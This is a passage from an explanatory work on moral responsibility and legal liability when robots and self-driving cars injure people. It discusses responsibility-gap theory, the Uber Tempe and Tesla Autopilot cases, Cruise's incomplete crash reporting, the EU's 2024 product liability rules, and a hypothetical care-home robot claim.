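It can also be hard to tell who is responsible when no machine learning is involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Ryan, Porter and colleagues explain in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible. Some people unfairly escape blame, while others take too much. In the medicine robot's collision, each person involved might have foreseen part of the danger, but nobody knew about all of it. Control here is divided among people rather than lost to a machine, so assigning duties clearly can do more to solve the problem.

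The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example with the medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but the robot still hit a resident |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their part to the people affected | The remote helper cannot tell the resident's daughter why the robot moved as it did |
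| Public accountability | Anyone who must explain themselves to a public body | No inspector can question the engineer who chose the scanner's height |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can carry them out | The integrator and the care provider each expect the other to deal with trolleys |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. The other gaps have more practical remedies, such as better records, an inspector with the power to demand them, and a written agreement about trolleys.

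*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) starts earlier, at the design stage, with a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a machine to do and what they manage to write in its specification. A responsibility gap arises when people help to cause a harm but lack the control needed to deserve blame for it. A liability gap arises when the injured person is left to bear the loss. All three gaps have the same causes: surroundings too complex to describe fully, an unpredictable machine, and the transfer of decisions from people to that machine.

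Because of these shared causes, some safety measures also make responsibility clearer. Burton and colleagues give the example of limiting driverless cars to areas that their developers have mapped in detail. This makes the surroundings easier to specify. It also makes it harder for a company to say after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the danger, because the company chose and studied those streets.

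### The case against the gap

Sceptics reply that people can be held responsible for choosing to deploy an unpredictable machine. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but is to blame because dogs are known to bite. The manufacturer of the robot dog only had to realise that a machine that experiments with its own movements might knock over a small child, even if it could not foresee the gallop. It could then have fitted a speed limiter that the learning software could not change.

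The philosopher Peter Königs asks defenders of the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. If the manufacturer overlooked a risk it should have noticed, it is to blame in the ordinary way. If it took every reasonable precaution, the injury is an accident, like one caused by a tyre that bursts without warning. Matthias himself accepts that when a remotely controlled rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Defenders of the gap therefore have to show that harm from learning machines differs from other blameless accidents in a way that matters.

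Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. After an injury, people can blame someone, but they can also question the manufacturer, retrain the robot or withdraw it from use. His account describes well what a regulator needs, but it may not satisfy a bereaved family who want to know whether anyone did wrong.

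The sceptics are most persuasive when a single organisation chose to deploy the machine, knew how it might fail and could have made it safer. Their reply doesn't apply to a care worker who never chose the robot. And a manufacturer that accepted a small risk for good reasons can explain its decision without being guilty of a death. The sceptics therefore make a strong case that somebody can usually answer for a harm, but not that somebody always deserves blame for it.

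Matthias's later views are closer to theirs than his original paper suggests. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argues that people should welcome some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. Suppose two residents fall at the same moment and the only care worker on duty can help just one. She may feel guilty for years about the other, even if she chose as well as anyone could. Letting a machine decide whom to help first would spare her that burden.

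Danaher's argument is strongest for real dilemmas in which a person would decide no better than the machine. It does not excuse a company whose robot hits someone because a scanner was badly placed, since nobody faced a tragic choice. Even in the case of the two falls, the care home would have to explain why only one person was on duty.

The philosopher Munch and others similarly note that a responsibility gap can protect individuals from unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues discuss this view but reject it as a reason to leave gaps alone. They want to narrow gaps so that organisations learn from mistakes and avoid putting people in positions where they are likely to be blamed unfairly.

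### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, identified the opposite problem, in which a person takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and its maker, just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public attention settled on the operators or pilots, although the automation had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

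Clinicians who become "liability sinks" for software are in a similar position, as are remote assistants who must answer a badly worded prompt within seconds. The same accident can also create both a moral crumple zone and a responsibility gap. When a company's decisions are spread over dozens of meetings, the person at the controls is much easier to identify and blame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. A human was on the loop, since the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

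The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | No change |
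| 2.6 | Bicycle | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | A one-second delay before any emergency braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Burton and colleagues describe a similar weakness in learned software generally. It may rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and only 26% likely in the next, although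 a person would see almost no difference between the two.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The software's braking limit was 7 metres per second per second. If the car had braked that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to reach full force.

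Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

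#### The safety driver and the company

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, and the investigators found that Vasquez would have had a clear view. Even if she had taken 2.7 seconds to respond, the average in the research on takeovers, and then braked at 7 metres per second per second, she could have stopped within about 82 metres.

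But she looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. According to the NTSB, she had placed her phone there, and records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers, however, said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

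Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. It originally put two employees in each car but changed to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to test more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. A camera recorded her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the recordings before the crash. The company knew that safety drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, mostly by checking after someone reported a possible violation. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

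The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works), Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, but a reader who sees only the probable cause could easily conclude that it blamed Vasquez.

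#### Who faced prosecution?

The local county attorney had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county reviewed the case. In a short letter that gave no detailed reasons, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

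The crash does not fit Matthias's argument well, because people at Uber could have foreseen it. The company used motorised dummies to train safety drivers to look out for people crossing away from marked crossings, and the drivers met such people routinely, but its software did not account for them. Uber could also have made the car safer. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had removed the braking delay and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. It had also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with an updated version of the software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

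The sceptics are most persuasive in cases like this, since Uber chose to test a car whose weaknesses it could have discovered. But the problem of many hands remained. The accident report attributes the decisions to Uber's self-driving division, not to the individuals who made them. Because of the settlement, no civil court examined those decisions either.

Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez could steer and brake at any moment, and she broke a clear rule, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But only she received a criminal sentence for a death to which the company had also contributed. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that, with nobody else in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". Vasquez was at fault for looking away, but research on vigilance had long given Uber reason to expect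 that some of its safety drivers would.

### Charting responsibility before an accident

Ryan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to demonstrate a type of chart called a responsibility model. The first version links people, institutions and AI systems to the tasks they are supposed to do, and labels each link with a type of responsibility. In the second version, engineers add guide words such as "late" or "insufficient" to the tasks that failed, then change the labels to show the consequences. The table gives part of the result.

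| Who or what | Planned task | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Warned too late; a cause, but not morally responsible |
| Vasquez | Watch the road and intervene | Did both inadequately; answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Uber | Assess risks, monitor safety drivers, build a safety culture | Assessed and monitored too little; answerable as an institution |
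| Herzberg | Follow the rules of the road | Contributed to the cause; would have been answerable if she had survived |

Someone is answerable if others can fairly ask them to justify what they did. Whether they also deserve blame depends on the reasons they give.

Such a chart could have strengthened Uber's safety case before the crash. An ordinary list of hazards might have included the software failing to recognise a pedestrian, with the safety driver intervening as the remedy. The chart would also have shown that someone at Uber had to monitor the safety driver. An engineer who added "insufficient" to that task would have asked what happens if nobody watches the recordings. Adding "late" to the software's warning would have shown the engineer that both failures increase the burden on the same person. Uber could then have put the second employee back in the car before testing continued.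 The chart would also have shown which tasks were assigned to "Uber" and not to a named manager.

The Tempe charts don't prove that engineers would have noticed these problems in time, because the York team drew them after reading the accident report. The team also charted a tool that predicts complications of diabetes, to illustrate an analysis before deployment, but the failures in that example were hypothetical. The charts do not show how much each failure contributed. A company that wanted to hide its weak supervision could leave it out of a chart as easily as out of a list of hazards.

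### Answering for a machine in advance

People who set a machine's limits beforehand, as Baum and colleagues recommend, can also be answerable for harm they did not foresee. The philosophers derive this from the duties of a role. Just as a driver must guard against collisions, someone who delegates work to an AI agent must guard against the harms it might cause. They fulfil that duty by setting the agent's rules, inspecting what it does and revising the rules. If harm still occurs, their responsibility depends mainly on whether the rules and inspections were adequate, regardless of whether anyone could have predicted the particular action.

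They call this "strict moral answerability", because it applies even to a person who did nothing wrong. That person can show that the rules were sound, or admit that they were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as a gap that nobody could reasonably have noticed. Blame is appropriate only if both replies fail. The people affected are entitled to an answer even when engineers cannot reconstruct why the machine acted as it did.

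The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. On this view, the maker of Tom's lifting robot is answerable even if it never thought of lawnmowers, because it knew that the robot could pull too hard. It has to explain what limit it set on the force and why.

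This reply fills the gap in explanation but not the gap in blame. If the maker's force limit was reasonable, Tom is owed an explanation even though nobody deserves blame. Matthias could accept that, since his main concern was the injustice of blaming people for actions they could not control. The approach also allows several parties to be fully answerable for the same harm, so the maker remains fully answerable even though the care home is too.

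Baum and colleagues developed the account for one person supervising an AI agent, using the example of an agent that handles a researcher's email. They do not extend it to institutions or to several people sharing oversight, although most robots in factories and care homes are overseen in this way. They also warn that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control. To apply the idea, a care provider could name one person to answer for the medicine robot's routes and another for its speed limits. Both would need the authority to change those rules or withdraw the robot, because a manager who had to answer for rules she could not change would be another moral crumple zone.

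## Who pays when a machine injures someone, and how is fault proved?

The money for an injured person's care may come from the person who made a mistake, that person's employer, the machine's manufacturer, a workplace injury scheme or an insurer.

### Routes to compensation

| Route | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The careless person or company | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | A careful defendant pays nothing |
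| Employer's liability for staff | The employer | That an employee was at fault while doing the job | Usually excludes a contractor's staff |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, sometimes an importer or seller | A defect, and an injury that the defect caused | Does not cover careless use of a sound product |
| Workplace injury scheme | The employer's insurer or a public fund | That the injury arose from work | Workers only, with limited payments |
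| Insurer pays first | The vehicle's insurer | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | In Britain, road vehicles only |

If a care provider puts one worker on a shift that needs three, an injured resident can claim against the provider for understaffing without showing that the worker did anything wrong. To hold the provider liable for the worker's conduct instead, the resident would have to show that the worker was at fault.

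English law makes exceptions to the exclusion of contractors, because some organisations cannot hand over their duty of care along with the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for contractors' carelessness during a pupil's swimming lesson. The child was vulnerable and in the school's care, and the lesson was part of what the school had undertaken to provide. A care home resident could make the same argument about the delivery of her medicines.

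Workers have extra protection. American workers' compensation pays medical bills and part of lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, workers usually give up the right to sue their employer, though they can still sue the robot's manufacturer. This gives an injured factory worker a reason to look for a defect in the robot even if the employer's shortcuts were the main cause. British workers can sue their employers, which must carry insurance. A 1969 Act also treats the employer as negligent if a defect in equipment it supplied injures a worker and the defect was someone else's fault, such as the manufacturer's. The Act doesn't cover a resident hit by the same robot.

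Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The payment may be lower if the injured person was partly to blame. A policy can exclude the policyholder's own injuries if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The Act applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so the rule is still largely untested.

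### The EU's new rules on defective products

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces the old rules for products that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers.

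The maker of the machine and the maker of a defective component are both liable. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is no importer or representative, the company that stores and dispatches the product is liable. A seller is liable only if none of these parties can be identified and the seller fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, call this a cascade, which helps claimants find a defendant within the EU.

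Deployers are not on the list, so a care home that uses a robot badly is not liable under these rules. But a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. An integrator could therefore be liable if it converted a delivery robot into one that guides residents by the arm.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users, so a care home robot has to suit people who are unsteady on their feet. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes mistakes that a machine's user makes through lack of concentration. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that the overseer will be perfectly attentive, and warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective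 machine safe.

The preamble also covers machines like Matthias's robot dog. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Member states may remove this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the defence succeeds, the injured person may have to bear the loss that Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed for.

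#### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. In some situations it must also presume part of the claim unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

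| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
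| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of machine learning, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove matters most for software built with machine learning. The injured person does not have to explain how the software works or why that makes the case hard to prove. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so an unexplained injury isn't enough by itself. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which courts may have to reconcile with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

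#### Updates and other people's mistakes

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within its control, or from a missing update needed for safety. The manufacturer is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

An update that substantially modifies the machine starts a new ten-year period for claims. The Directive's preamble treats the modified machine as supplied or put into service on the date of the change, so a robot sold in 2025 might come under the new rules after a major update in 2027. However, a manufacturer could argue that the preamble can't extend the Directive's scope.

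If a defective product and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, though it can later try to recover part of the money from the other person. The court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

#### Which countries are ready?

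Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules apply there from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were also on course to adopt the rules in the autumn.

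In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps its existing law while the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consults on changes.

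### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have helped someone suing a deployer that had misused a machine that had no defect. Courts could have ordered the makers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had influenced what the AI system did. A deployer could have been at fault for ignoring the instructions or for failing to monitor or suspend the system.

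The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence. A resident in one country may be able to obtain the care home's staffing records before trial, while a resident in another may have to identify each document first.

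The lost protection was narrower than the proposal's title suggests. An injured person would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The preamble also excluded harm caused by a person who had merely taken the system's advice into account. A patient whose doctor followed a system's bad dosing advice would probably have gained nothing from the proposal.

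### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, so McGee was on the loop. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

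The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

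Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. This would reduce its total to $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to the full $129 million in compensation, which would put the limit at $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The case was still pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, argues that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and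 Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That is a good reason to limit Tesla's share of the compensation, as the jury did. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a third of the harm. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is one of the questions on appeal.

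The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the overseer was distracted, whereas in Tempe the only criminal sentence went to the safety driver. The outcome could differ under the EU's new rules, which would make Tesla liable for all of the bystanders' compensation if a court found the car defective. Tesla could then try to recover part of it from McGee. Punitive damages on this scale would be very unlikely there.

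### The safety case as evidence

In a negligence claim, a safety case can help either side. The medicine robot's manufacturer could use it to show that engineers looked for hazards, tested the brakes in the home's corridors and had a good reason for the scanner's height. But the same document could show that the company knew of a danger and left a person to manage it. The safety case relies on the remote helper, and on camera coverage of every doorway, to keep the robot from moving on before the way is clear. If the company put the robot into service after a test report showed that the camera missed two doorways, the resident's lawyer would have evidence that the company knew the helper could not do the job.

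Under the Product Liability Directive, the document may help the resident more than the manufacturer. The manufacturer can't escape liability by proving it was careful, though good test results may help show that the robot was not defective. If the hazard log describes the blind spot, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

A safety case also contains figures that a court could use to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. Htin describes the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which treats a company as negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose an extra scanner would prevent the 0.05 injuries a year estimated earlier, at an average loss of €40,000 each. The expected loss is then €2,000 a year, so the company would be negligent if it left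 out a scanner costing €500 a year, but not one costing €3,000. Under Britain's ALARP test, the company might have to fit the €3,000 scanner too, because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the €2,000 expected loss.

The prospect of disclosure could make engineers less honest in safety cases. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read the hazard log may leave out a doubt that colleagues needed to know. Reed Smith warns companies that even their in-house lawyers' communications lack protection in many EU countries. A court can order a company to compile the evidence it has, but the company can't disclose a doubt that nobody wrote down. Investigators can partly make up for this by comparing the safety case with records of what the machine did.

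### Event logs and the ethical black box

To reconstruct the collision, investigators would need the medicine robot's speed, scanner readings and software version. They would also need the picture the remote helper saw, the wording of the request and the helper's answer. These records need a common clock. If the robot's and the support centre's clocks differ by two seconds, it may be impossible to tell whether the resident stepped out before or after the helper answered.

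In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened.

Such a recorder has limits. If a trolley hides the resident from the scanner, the log may show an empty corridor until the bumper touches her. Investigators may be unable to tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it missed someone in plain view. A recorder that stores video would also capture residents in their nightclothes, so the care home would have to decide who may watch the recordings and how long to keep them. The AI Act lets a hospital delete a high-risk pump's logs after six months unless another rule requires it to keep them, but an injured patient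 has three years to start a product liability claim.

The new Directive gives manufacturers a reason to provide logs. According to its preamble, a court must presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required ability to record its operation. That presumption doesn't help if the log exists but the manufacturer shows only part of it.

#### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

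Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to rely on the video to show it, and that connection problems had interrupted the video in some meetings. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

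Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The car had recorded video of what happened, but the regulators depended on Cruise to show it to them. Anyone who saw only the first part could reasonably have blamed the human driver for all the woman's injuries. The rest showed that Cruise's software made a separate mistake after the car had stopped.

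The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also struggled to get records. Their lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the evidence was there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. An injured person with less money for experts might never have found the evidence. It would be safer for the machine to send a sealed copy of its log to an independent body immediately after any collision, so that the manufacturer never holds the only copy.

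### The resident's claim

Suppose the medicine robot's collision happens in 2028, in an EU country that has adopted the new rules. The robot went on sale in February 2027, so the Machinery Regulation's supervision rules also apply to it. As before, the remote helper orders the robot past the linen trolley but cannot see the resident's doorway. The resident breaks her hip in the fall, and the court values her claim at €100,000.

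| Defendant and route | What she has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remote helper, for negligence | The helper should have realised that the picture left out a doorway | The helper may have had no way of knowing |
| Remote-support firm, as the helper's employer | The same fault by the helper | Fails if the helper was careful |
| Remote-support firm, for its own negligence | Bad training, unclear instructions or too many robots per helper | The firm holds the records |
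| Care provider, for its own negligence | Managers let trolleys block corridors although the safety case assumed clear ones | The home may be able to show regular checks |
| Manufacturer, for a defective product | A defect and a causal link, with the help of presumptions | The manufacturer may prove that the robot was sound |

A claim against the helper also depends on whether the helper owed the injured resident a duty of care. Koopman argues that anyone in such a role should owe one. Workplace schemes would not cover her because she is a resident, but the care worker could have used one if the robot had hit them instead. A rule like Britain's, which requires the insurer to pay first, would not apply because the robot is not a road vehicle.

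Her best claim is against the manufacturer. If the doorway was part of the robot's working area, the robot did not comply with the Machinery Regulation when it accepted the helper's order. That rule is mandatory and meant to prevent this kind of injury, so the court would presume a defect. It would probably also presume that the defect caused her fall, because collisions are a typical result of moving a robot without a full view. The manufacturer could try to prove that the doorway was on the helper's screen. It could not reduce her compensation by proving that the helper was careless or that a care worker had left the trolley there.

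She might also argue that the remote support is a defective part of the robot. The Directive treats a connected digital service as a component if the machine needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls or authorises it. The robot needs remote support to get past a blockage. But the Directive does not apply to services as such, and it is unclear whether a person's bad judgement can be a defect in a digital service. A frozen picture or a delayed command would more easily count as a defect.

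In England, the resident could not rely on these presumptions. She might do better to sue the care provider, using the argument from *Woodland*. She would then have to prove that the remote-support firm or its helper was careless. If everyone had taken reasonable care, she would have to sue under the older product liability law and prove the defect herself.

#### How contracts move the loss

Suppose the manufacturer pays the resident the full €100,000. It then seeks contributions from the other companies, and a court decides that the manufacturer should bear 50% of the loss, the remote-support firm 30% and the care provider 20%. Their contracts can change this division:

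| Contract terms | Manufacturer bears | Remote-support firm bears | Care provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on liability | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| The remote-support firm's liability to the manufacturer stops at €10,000 | €70,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| The same cap, and the care provider promises to cover the manufacturer's remaining losses from collisions in blocked corridors | €0 | €10,000 | €90,000 |

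The resident receives €100,000 in every row, but in the last one the care provider pays most of the loss and can't change the robot's software. The manufacturer could fix the blind spot but has no financial reason to. A small care home that signs the manufacturer's standard terms may not notice the promise until after an accident. It should at least check that its own insurance covers such promises, because some liability policies exclude them.

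### Should the operator always pay?

One proposal is to make operators pay for injuries whether or not they were careless. The injured person would not have to find out whether the scanner, the helper or the trolley was to blame. German law already makes the registered keeper of a car liable in this way. A government bill would introduce keeper liability for e-scooters, so that people injured by them can claim more easily (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*).

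In 2020, the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a €2 million limit for death or injury. "Operator" would have covered both the organisation that controls the machine's use and any company that provides continuous remote technical support. For the medicine robot, the care provider and the remote-support firm could both have counted as operators. The Commission left strict liability out of its 2022 proposal.

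Care providers could object that they would pay for design faults they can't detect or repair. Some might decide against robots that are safer than the equipment they have. A right to recover the money from the manufacturer would answer much of this objection, provided that contracts could not remove that right. But providers would still need enough cash or insurance to pay the claim before seeking repayment.

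Htin opposes strict liability for developers, calling it an "onerous tax on innovation" where the risks are unforeseeable. Htin also argues that strict liability suits static products, while negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor systems that change. The second argument is weak because the new Directive keeps manufacturers liable for software and updates they control. The objection about cost is stronger, but abandoning strict liability would shift the cost to injured people or public health services.

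### A new standard for negligence

Htin would keep negligence but change what counts as reasonable care. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a machine without designing the job around what people can do. Developers and deployers would share a duty to monitor the system and report failures. If nobody could explain an injury, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risks.

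This would protect overseers better than a rule based only on whether they were watching. A care home that asked one worker to watch a robot and put twenty residents to bed could be negligent even if the worker missed an obvious collision. Having to justify the workload would also put pressure on managers before an accident.

The defence for developers is more doubtful. Htin would accept compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of care, and mentions general AI risk management frameworks. But a company can document every step of such a framework without testing how far a robot travels on wet vinyl before it stops. The Nimrod safety case also looked complete to the people who signed it. Courts could reduce this problem by accepting only standards that cover the hazard that caused the injury.

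In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way to trace fault from a machine's behaviour to the people behind it. They would examine what goals the machine pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then chart how these features link to developers, deployers and users. They treat the machine's predictions as a substitute for evidence of foresight. If the medicine robot's software had calculated a high chance of a hidden person and the robot had moved anyway, its designers would need to explain why.

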